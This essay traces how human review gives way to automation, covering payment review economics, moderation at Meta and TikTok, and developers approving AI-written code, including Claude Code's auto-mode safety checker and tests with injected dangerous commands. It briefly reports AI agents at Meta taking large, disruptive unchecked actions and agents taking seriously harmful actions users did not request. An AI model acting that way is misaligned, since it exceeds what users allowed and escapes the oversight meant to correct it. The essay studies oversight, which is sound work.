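Review is worthwhile when the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch and the harm each error does, exceeds the cost of a review. At a hypothetical company, software approves a million payments a year. Each review costs $1, and the software is wrong 2 percent of the time at first. Later the software improves, and reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

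| | Error rate | Catch rate | Average harm per error | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2% | 80% | $100 | $1.60 |
| After the software improves | 0.5% | 50% | $100 | $0.25 |
| The same, with a rare disaster | 0.5% | 50% | about $600 | $1.50 |

In the second row, the company spends $1 to save 25 cents and should stop reviewing. The third row describes the same software, except that one error in 100,000 costs $50 million. That adds $500 to the average harm per error, so review is worth its cost again.

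The company can hardly tell the second row from the third. At 5,000 errors a year, the software makes the $50 million error about once in 20 years. In an ordinary year, the company spends $1 million on review and prevents about $250,000 of losses. A manager who cancels the reviews appears to save $750,000 a year, and has a 78 percent chance of going five years without the $50 million error.

The third row is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers catch half of the disastrous errors. If they catch fewer than about 30 percent, review costs more than it saves, and the players in the baggage game found only 27 percent of the rarest items. The company would do better to review selectively. If only 1 percent of payments are large enough to cause the disaster, it could spend $50 on a careful review of each of those and nothing on the rest. That would cost $500,000 a year and, if the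 reviewers caught half of the disastrous errors, save an average of $1.25 million.

### Releasing the person as confidence grows

Interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* showed that many organisations expect to reduce human review in steps. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to check, contain and understand what the system does. Some organisations already fall short of this. In one national ministry, 94 percent of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it.

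AI developers also expect human review to shrink. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that having people oversee every action of very powerful future models will be too costly. It expects limited oversight to prevent harm in the average case but not necessarily in rare failures, and suggests handing much of the checking to cheaper AI systems. That could work well as a way to reduce costs. An AI check that cost one cent and caught half the errors would be well worth having even in the second row of the table. But an AI checker might have the same blind spots as the system it checks, in which case it would miss the errors that matter most.

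Reducing review as confidence grows is safe only if people lose confidence when the machine gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may not. In its experiment, 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

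The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and these unaided answers didn't get significantly worse. They still had the skill, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent of the physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly about changes, only 37.5 percent said they had noticed. This was a short laboratory task in which the AI's reliability fell unusually steeply. A slow decline in a busy hospital would probably be harder to notice.

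Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a system is ready to work alone. A manager who sees a thousand approvals and no rejections can't tell whether the software made no mistakes or the reviewer stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects the training of later systems.

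### Is drift only visible in hindsight?

One objection is that researchers see drift only because they know how the story ended. As Rasmussen points out, people never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike simply by working to rule, so investigators can find somebody who broke a rule after any accident. Vaughan thought the presidential commission on Challenger had made this mistake, and told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". The famous cases were also all disasters. Rasmussen drew on Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and hardly anyone studies a factory that drops a useless inspection and runs safely for 30 years.

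Removing a check is often sensible, too. Airlines removed the flight engineer without measurable loss of safety. Rasmussen called rule violations by plant operators "quite rational" given their workload. Evans and colleagues think the tendency to overlook rare things is "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, since someone who thinks they have seen something very rare, such as a flying saucer, is usually wrong.

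This objection is largely right about individual shortcuts. It is a much weaker defence of a company that has cut its reviews without knowing which row of the table applies to it, because such a company could be right only by luck.

To tell sensible thinning from drift, an outsider can check what the company knew when it cut review, even before anything goes wrong. A good safety record doesn't distinguish them, because either can go many years without a disaster. The company needs an error count from people who recheck a random sample of decisions without seeing the first verdict. The number of errors that the regular reviewers report isn't enough, because it falls both when the software improves and when reviewers stop reading. The company should also be willing to bring review back after a new software release or a rise in errors. Review that only ever decreases, whatever the evidence,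 is a strong sign of drift.

The rarer an error is, the more rechecks it takes to rule out. If people recheck n randomly chosen decisions and find no error of a certain kind, they can be about 95 percent confident that such errors occur in fewer than 3/n of all decisions. Three thousand rechecks with no errors put the rate below one in a thousand, which is enough if an error costs $100. But the $50 million error occurs once in 20 million payments. Ruling out that rate would take about 60 million rechecks with no errors, which is every payment the company makes in 60 years.

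No realistic amount of experience could justify ending review in that case, but the company could change the conditions. Rasmussen's main advice was to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people can work near it without crossing it by accident. A hard limit does this for payments, as it does for trades. If the software can't pay out more than $10,000 without a person's approval, its worst error costs $10,000, the average harm per error returns to about $100, and the company can justifiably stop reviewing the smaller payments.

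## Content moderation passes from people to AI, 2016 to 2026

Social media platforms can't cap the harm from a moderation mistake the way a company can cap its losses by limiting the payments its software makes. One wrong removal can close somebody's business, and one missed threat can get someone hurt. But users post far too much for people to read it all, so platforms split the work between people and software, and the software's share has grown over the past decade.

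### How a post reaches a reviewer

Platforms find rule-breaking posts through user reports and classifiers, which are programs trained on posts that people have already judged. A classifier gives each new post a score, roughly the estimated chance that the post breaks a particular rule. Other programs recognise copies of pictures and videos that the platform has already removed.

The platform compares each post's score with two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold without human review and leaves up those that score below the lower one. Posts in between go into a queue for human reviewers, along with many user reports. Software usually puts the most dangerous and fastest-spreading posts first. Users who disagree with a removal can appeal, which traditionally meant that another person reviewed the post.

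Reviewers judge the posts in their queue. Posts that score above the upper threshold are automatically removed, and a person sees the removal only if the user appeals and the platform gives the appeal to a person. The reviewers' decisions also become training examples for the next classifier, so good reviewing helps reduce the need for reviewers.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose a platform's classifier scores posts from 0 to 100, and 100,000 posts a day score 60 or more.

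| Score | Posts per day | Harmless posts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 40,000 | 800 |
| 85 to 95 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 60 to 85 | 30,000 | 9,000 |

Suppose a platform's software removes the 40,000 posts a day that score above 95 and sends the 60,000 that score between 60 and 95 to human reviewers. If the platform lowers the upper threshold to 85, the software removes 70,000 posts a day and people review 30,000, so the platform needs half as many reviewers. If 3,000 of the posts that people no longer review are harmless, and reviewers would have spared 80 percent of them, the platform wrongly removes 2,400 more posts a day.

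A platform can lower the score at which its software acts without human review, and it doesn't have to announce the change. Its help page may say that people review a post whenever the software isn't sure, and that remains true because only the definition of "sure" has changed. Human review can also decline while the threshold stays the same. If engineers retrain the classifier and the new version tends to give higher scores, more posts pass 95 and fewer reach a person.

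Raising the lower threshold also shrinks the queue. More harmful posts stay up, but there are fewer complaints because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its software would need much higher confidence to remove a post, and that it would mostly wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations. By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of that fall would have happened even without better software, because a platform that removes fewer posts also removes fewer harmless ones.

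### Hiring people until the software was ready

Platforms hired moderators on a large scale after the 2016 American election, when politicians blamed them for spreading false stories and Russian propaganda. In May 2017, after several people had broadcast killings on Facebook, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it had. Google promised in December 2017 to have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. By 2019 about 15,000 people reviewed posts for Facebook, most of them employees of outside contractors.

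At the time, executives described AI as a complement to human reviewers. Susan Wojcicki, who ran YouTube, wrote that machine learning was helping reviewers remove nearly five times as many videos as before. Zuckerberg told American senators in April 2018 that within five to ten years AI would understand enough linguistic nuance to flag posts more accurately, but "today, we're just not there on that". His forecast was good, since 2026 falls within that period.

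Zuckerberg also admitted in November 2018 that Facebook's human reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

### The moderators go home, 2020

The pandemic suddenly left platforms with far fewer reviewers. YouTube's classifiers had mostly flagged videos for a person to judge, but in March 2020 the company sent most of its reviewers home and let the software remove more videos without human review. YouTube warned that some of the removed videos would not have broken any rule.

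| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |

Removals nearly doubled, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. YouTube had chosen to accept more mistakes on violent extremism and child safety because it thought missing a harmful video in those areas was worse than removing a harmless one. Removals in those two areas more than tripled. The figures reflect lower thresholds as well as missing reviewers, so we can't tell from them how well the software would have done with the old thresholds.

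They also leave the true error rate very uncertain. YouTube reinstated 1.4 percent of the videos it removed that spring, but users had appealed only about 3 percent of removals. The share of mistakes was probably higher than 1.4 percent, because many people don't bother to appeal, but well below half, because people who had broken the rules had less reason to appeal.

In September 2020, YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human review because people were better at nuanced decisions. YouTube only partly restored it. Software was much faster, and more than half of the videos removed that spring had come down before anyone watched them.

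Facebook acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-harm between April and June, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter. On Instagram, action against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half. Facebook said it relied on people to find new material of these kinds before software could find copies. Its removals of hate speech more than doubled over the same three months because it had extended automatic detection to more languages.

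Facebook also had too few people to handle appeals normally, so it could no longer count many of its wrongful removals just as it began to rely more on software. That November, more than 200 moderators wrote in an open letter that "the AI wasn't up to the job". They were also protesting against an order to return to the office during the pandemic.

### What the work does to moderators

A good reason to want software to moderate content is that the work exposes people to disturbing material. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who described seeing terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse during her three years moderating videos for TikTok.

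Moderators often do this work for low pay and under close supervision. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported on a Facebook contractor in Arizona whose moderators earned $28,800 a year and had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from what they saw. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court filings reported in December 2024. They were suing Meta and its contractor, so they may not be typical.

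If software can recognise copies of a murder video, no moderator should have to watch them. But automation protects moderators only if the platform uses it on disturbing posts. If software takes over the spam and leaves people with violent videos that are hard to classify, each hour of their work becomes more distressing. Protecting moderators is also a weak reason to automate decisions about fraud or impersonation, which rarely involve anything disturbing.

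### Meta's language models join the queue

In January 2025 Meta said it had started using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to give a second opinion on some posts before it acted. Fourteen months later, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026), it announced a much larger role for them. Meta said it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years", and only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. It also said it would rely less on outside contractors. These included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

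In its announcement of March 19, Meta wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" and that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta also promised in a policy page of the same date, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that people would "remain at the center of our approach".

Meta had reasons to want the change. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught. They could also spot likely account thefts from details that look innocent separately, such as a login from a new place followed by a new password and an edited profile. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. That might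 be a large improvement for users whose language hardly any moderator could read. Meta also listed repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology.

The change then happened faster than "the next few years" had suggested. The Financial Times reported that by June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests. The goal for some categories of violation was 90 percent or more by the end of 2026, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.

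These review requests are largely the cases that the older software had left to people. Meta had automated the easy decisions for years and was now using AI on the rest. It had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Some employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models were blocking harmless posts and that Meta had too few measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism. It also denied the suggestion by some of the newspaper's sources that it was automating mainly to help pay for its investments in AI.

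### Half the reviews, but not half the staff

Press coverage often confused the share of reviews with the share of reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) refers to staff in its headline, but the article is about 90 percent of review tasks. It applies the goal to nearly all posts and ads on Meta's platforms, whereas Wallace limits the goal to some categories of violation and heise to certain types of content.

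AI's share of reviews can be much larger than the share of reviewers it replaces. Suppose 100 posts are waiting for review. Ninety take one minute each and ten take nine minutes each. If AI handles the ninety quick ones, it does 90 percent of the reviews but only half of the 180 minutes of work, so the platform still needs half its reviewers. It needs more than half if the AI's mistakes lead to more appeals and people handle them.

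The number of moderators Meta has cut is harder to establish because contractors' employees, who were cut first according to heise, don't appear in Meta's own staff numbers. In May, Meta also laid off about 8,000 of its own employees, roughly a tenth. Those laid off included people who judged accounts and handled appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

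In August, Reuters revealed that the May layoffs were part of a larger plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation). Executives had considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent and having small groups of staff oversee AI agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The night before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg cancelled a second round planned for November.

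The 60 percent figure is weak evidence about moderation. Meta confirmed it but said that it applied only to certain teams, which it wouldn't name, and that the exercise had left out several major units, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The investigation is better evidence of how AI agents behaved elsewhere in the company. An internal post in April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Major technical and security incidents had risen 40 percent in a year.

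More specific evidence about moderators came on November 25, when the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. They described "skeleton teams" and said layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee kept trying to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. These are accounts from unhappy insiders, and Meta hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute them.

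### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" means

Meta told the Guardian and other newspapers that its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations. That is a modest improvement. If reviewers still got 10 cases in 100 wrong, the rate Zuckerberg gave in 2018, the AI would get 8.7 wrong.

A better average can also hide more mistakes where they matter most. Suppose people make 80 mistakes about scams and 20 about political posts, while AI makes 47 and 40 on the same cases. The total falls from 100 to 87, a 13 percent improvement, but mistakes about political posts double. Meta's employees described something like this pattern when they said the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English.

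Comparing AI with rushed contractors can make it look better than it would against a well-run team, because reviewers with more time and better information would probably make fewer mistakes. Reviewers' mistakes are also at least partly scattered, since different people misjudge different posts, while a single model that misclassifies a slogan can remove it everywhere within minutes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter. This rate is of little help in judging the shift from human to AI moderation, because it is a share of everything posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. If users posted 200 billion items, 0.1 percent would be 200 million wrongful removals. The share of removals that were wrong would be more useful.

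Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. Changes in labelling already affect this measurement. Nudity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the sampled posts. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the samples, posts that they misjudge could be missing from the statistics as well.

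### The March promises in November

Meta has kept its promise to use fewer contractors, and some people still review content. The phrase "over the next few years" was misleading about the pace, since the models were doing half the reviews three months later. It is impossible to tell from an average whether Meta waited until each system consistently did better than people.

The promise about appeals looks the weakest. In March, Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, learned that Meta had marked their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal in an automated reply that included the sentence "You cannot request another review of this decision." EU law forbids platforms from deciding such complaints by automated means alone. More than 60,000 people have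 signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, Constantin reports.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but not of the appeals process, which is supposed to correct mistakes whichever tool made them. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper stepped in.

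Other users had made similar complaints to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The board received more than 750 public comments for a case about a disabled Instagram account. Many commenters said that Meta's decisions seemed to involve no human oversight, "even on appeals", according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. The board asked Meta to prioritize human review in borderline cases and to disclose the role of automation.

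People targeted by an account can also struggle to get a review. According to the digital-rights group SMEX, the disabled account had been targeting a woman journalist, who had to use personal contacts at Meta to get its posts reviewed. Meta had disabled the account in 2025, so the new systems didn't create this problem, but cutting the people who handle appeals is unlikely to solve it.

Meta still offered quick human review in some cases during elections in the autumn of 2026. The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts. The campaign also said that automatic translation had changed a phrase about Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, from "Flávio, future prisoner" to "Flávio future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone. It told the court that a person would review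 any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours, Wallace reports.

The organisers of the American No Kings protests had no such arrangement. On October 17, Meta suspended their Instagram account for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action, and they couldn't log in for several hours after that. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves the language models that review posts, so the case is weak evidence against those models. But a moderator who knew about the protests might have realised why the account was so busy.

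The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Publicity may have encouraged more people to report takedowns, so the true increase could be smaller. "A key role" for people could mean that they decide every appeal or only one in a thousand. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many appeals against disabled accounts people decide and how often they reverse the decision.

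### TikTok's cuts in Berlin, London and Dublin

TikTok has reduced its moderation staff in several European cities. In Berlin, about 150 trust and safety employees went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to eliminate their jobs. Their union, ver.di, said TikTok would replace them with AI and contractors, and demanded severance pay of three years' salary. In August TikTok announced cuts affecting hundreds of people in London. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the company had also cut 300 moderators in the Netherlands. On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to eliminate 40 percent of its jobs in Ireland, 667 in total, most of them in trust and safety.

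TikTok described the London cuts as a reorganisation that would concentrate its moderation work in fewer places and use more technology. The workers' unions called the AI immature and warned that users would be less safe. In London, the announcement came days before moderators were due to vote on union recognition, and former staff accused TikTok of trying to break the union, which it denied. AI also can't account for all the cuts, because some of the work moved to people in cheaper countries.

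TikTok removed more than 188 million videos between April and June 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection, compared with about 85 percent of removals a year or so earlier. The figure leaves out the videos that reviewers looked at and decided to keep. The other 3 percent of removals could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 62,000 a day. Ouazar told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. Those videos are likely to be harder to judge than the average removal.

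The Irish cuts go beyond video reviewers. In an open letter, the union Data-CWU said the threatened jobs included specialists who write the rules, experts in local languages, and staff who handle child abuse and violent extremism. Software can take over much of the routine reviewing, which many moderators would be better off not doing. But the software will apply whatever rules and thresholds the company gives it, and the staff the union listed are among those best placed to notice when these are wrong.

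## Software developers go from writing code to approving it, 2021 to 2026

At Meta and TikTok, managers decided how much reviewing to hand over to software, but software developers have made many of these decisions themselves, by choosing how much of an AI tool's work to read before accepting it. In about five years, many developers have gone from writing code with occasional suggestions to approving changes they didn't write.

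### From suggested lines to finished changes

In June 2021, GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, previewed a tool called Copilot and advertised it as an "AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share a computer, and one reads along while the other types. Copilot suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. The developer decided whether to keep each suggestion, and still wrote and reviewed the code, as *Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (2026) describes. By October 2024, AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, and engineers then reviewed and accepted it, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).

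*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes two later generations of tools. From early 2025, a developer could describe a task to an agent, which searched the code, edited several files, ran tests and tried again if they failed. The developer watched and approved its work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default needed the developer's permission before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The developer read each proposed action, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and allowed or refused it.

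In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers could assign tasks to, as they would to a colleague. It works on a remote computer and then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. The developer reads the changes and decides whether to merge them or send them back, but doesn't have to see the steps that led to them.

In his July 2026 essay *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani writes that developers most commonly hand an agent a limited task and stay close enough to interrupt. They rely increasingly on evidence the agent produces, such as passed tests and screenshots. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a search of public code on GitHub found 16.46 million commits (saved changes) credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier.

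### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

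Anthropic's explanation is, in effect, that experienced users move from in the loop (approving each action) to on the loop (monitoring the agent and intervening when needed). That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

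Long unsupervised runs were still rare when Anthropic collected these figures. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

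By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness.

Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing. In June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off. This looks like drift, since each user was only removing an annoying prompt.

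### Why Anthropic made automatic approval the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. A separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14, and in October the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

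One reason was convenience, since a developer can't give an agent a large task and walk away if it keeps stopping for permission. Anthropic also reported that teams and businesses using auto mode submitted about 25 percent more pull requests, though the people who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

The other reason was that the prompts protected people very little. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

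The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, while auto mode caught 800 that the testers approved. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. However, the testers had little to lose, and a developer protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that more careful reviewers would probably narrow it but not close it.

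Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But an AI model judged the harm, and most users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The switch to auto mode was closer to an announced replacement than to drift. Anthropic published a date for the switch and let users turn auto mode off. It also tested auto mode against the old arrangement, but the comparison was with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low standard. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

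People are much less compliant when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, rejecting it 39 percent of the time. Some may have changed their minds, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent intends to do, which users can compare with what they wanted. Kai, an engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, also oversees some tasks more closely than others. He uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but goes back to approving each item when the agent reviews another person's code for him.

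### Who reviews code at the AI companies

Claude Code writes 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had grown 200 percent in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's customers said reviewers only skimmed many pull requests.

Anthropic responded by having a team of AI agents review nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it themselves. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as wrong, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed. Anthropic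 described approval as "still a human call" and told InfoQ (2026) that the tool would support human reviewers, not replace them.

Four months later, two members of the Claude Code team described a more selective review system to the programmer Simon Willison. According to Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), an AI agent that works inside the messaging app Slack was landing 65 percent of the team's product pull requests. People still reviewed critical changes manually, but the team relied increasingly on automated review for the outer layers of the product. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in March, since a person may still click "approve" on the other changes, but that approval may involve much less reading.

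OpenAI has automated some approvals in its coding agent, Codex. Osmani describes a mode called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may take an action that would otherwise need the user's permission.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. It counted how many pull requests had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80 percent for changes with no trace of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed traces of it. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

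The difference was clearest among people who run fleets of agents. The share of their pull requests reviewed by humans fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 percent. The companies' most important code isn't public, so these rates may not apply to it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single employer. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

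| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, and the changes also got larger. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a gain of about 46 percent. The rest came from a rise across all developers at once, which may or may not have been due to AI. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other firms might gain less.

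The company's pull requests roughly tripled because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

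The same thing happens in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would hope for the opposite.

Developers also use AI for the reviewing still left to them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 percent let it post comments by itself. Most developers said they checked whether AI comments were valid. Still, a reviewer who understands a change only through an AI's explanation may miss what the explanation leaves out.

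### What reverts can and cannot show

To check whether the company was shipping more broken code, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are good evidence that code quality didn't suddenly collapse.

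Revert rates are much weaker evidence of whether human review was working. Suppose four changes in every hundred contain a serious fault, reviewers catch two, and the team later reverts the other two. Then the AI improves, so that only two changes in a hundred contain a serious fault, but reviewers now catch neither. The team still reverts two, so the revert rate is the same even though reviewers have gone from catching half of the serious faults to catching none.

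A team also has to notice a fault before reverting it. A security hole could go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone needs to change it. Even when developers find a fault, they may prefer to have an agent patch it quickly instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer at the company grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

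A steady revert rate could mean that the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, that the human reviews no longer being done had never caught many faults, or that the faults hadn't surfaced yet. The data from He and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, and the company would need to know before cutting human review further.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study whether AI tools led to more finished software as well as more code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools made 180 percent more commits and submitted about 150 percent more pull requests, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, which are versions packaged for people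 to use. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that code and the human work that follows it are strong complements. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, where a value below 1 means that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage produces 1 percent more. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no extra human effort, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only (1 − θ)^(−1/3), which is a gain of 26 percent if θ is 0.5.

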